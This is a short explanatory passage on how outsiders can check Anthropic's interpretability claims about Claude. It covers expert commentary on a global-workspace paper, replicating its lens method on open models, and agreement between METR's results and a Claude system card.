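Anthropic chooses which experiments on Claude to run and publish, and outsiders can't repeat the internal ones. It invited outside experts to comment on the July paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), they describe several rounds of exchanges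 with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June 2026, during which the paper changed partly in response to their questions. This was probably more useful than a review after publication. It could test the paper's argument, but not whether someone else would get the same numbers.

The method is easier to check than the results on Claude. The lens needs only a model's weights and some text, and readings for open models are already on Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability data. Researchers could apply it to the 32B Qwen distill and OLMo 3, where Cheng and colleagues have already found directions that change backtracking, and see whether it detects them. If it did, the "BUT" readings in Sonnet 4.5 would be stronger evidence. If it missed them, its readings would be weak evidence for or against backtracking in Claude.

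The agreement between METR's results and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card is the best outside evidence that Anthropic reports its measurements accurately. It covers only a behavioural test on one model, and Anthropic may no longer provide that model's raw traces.
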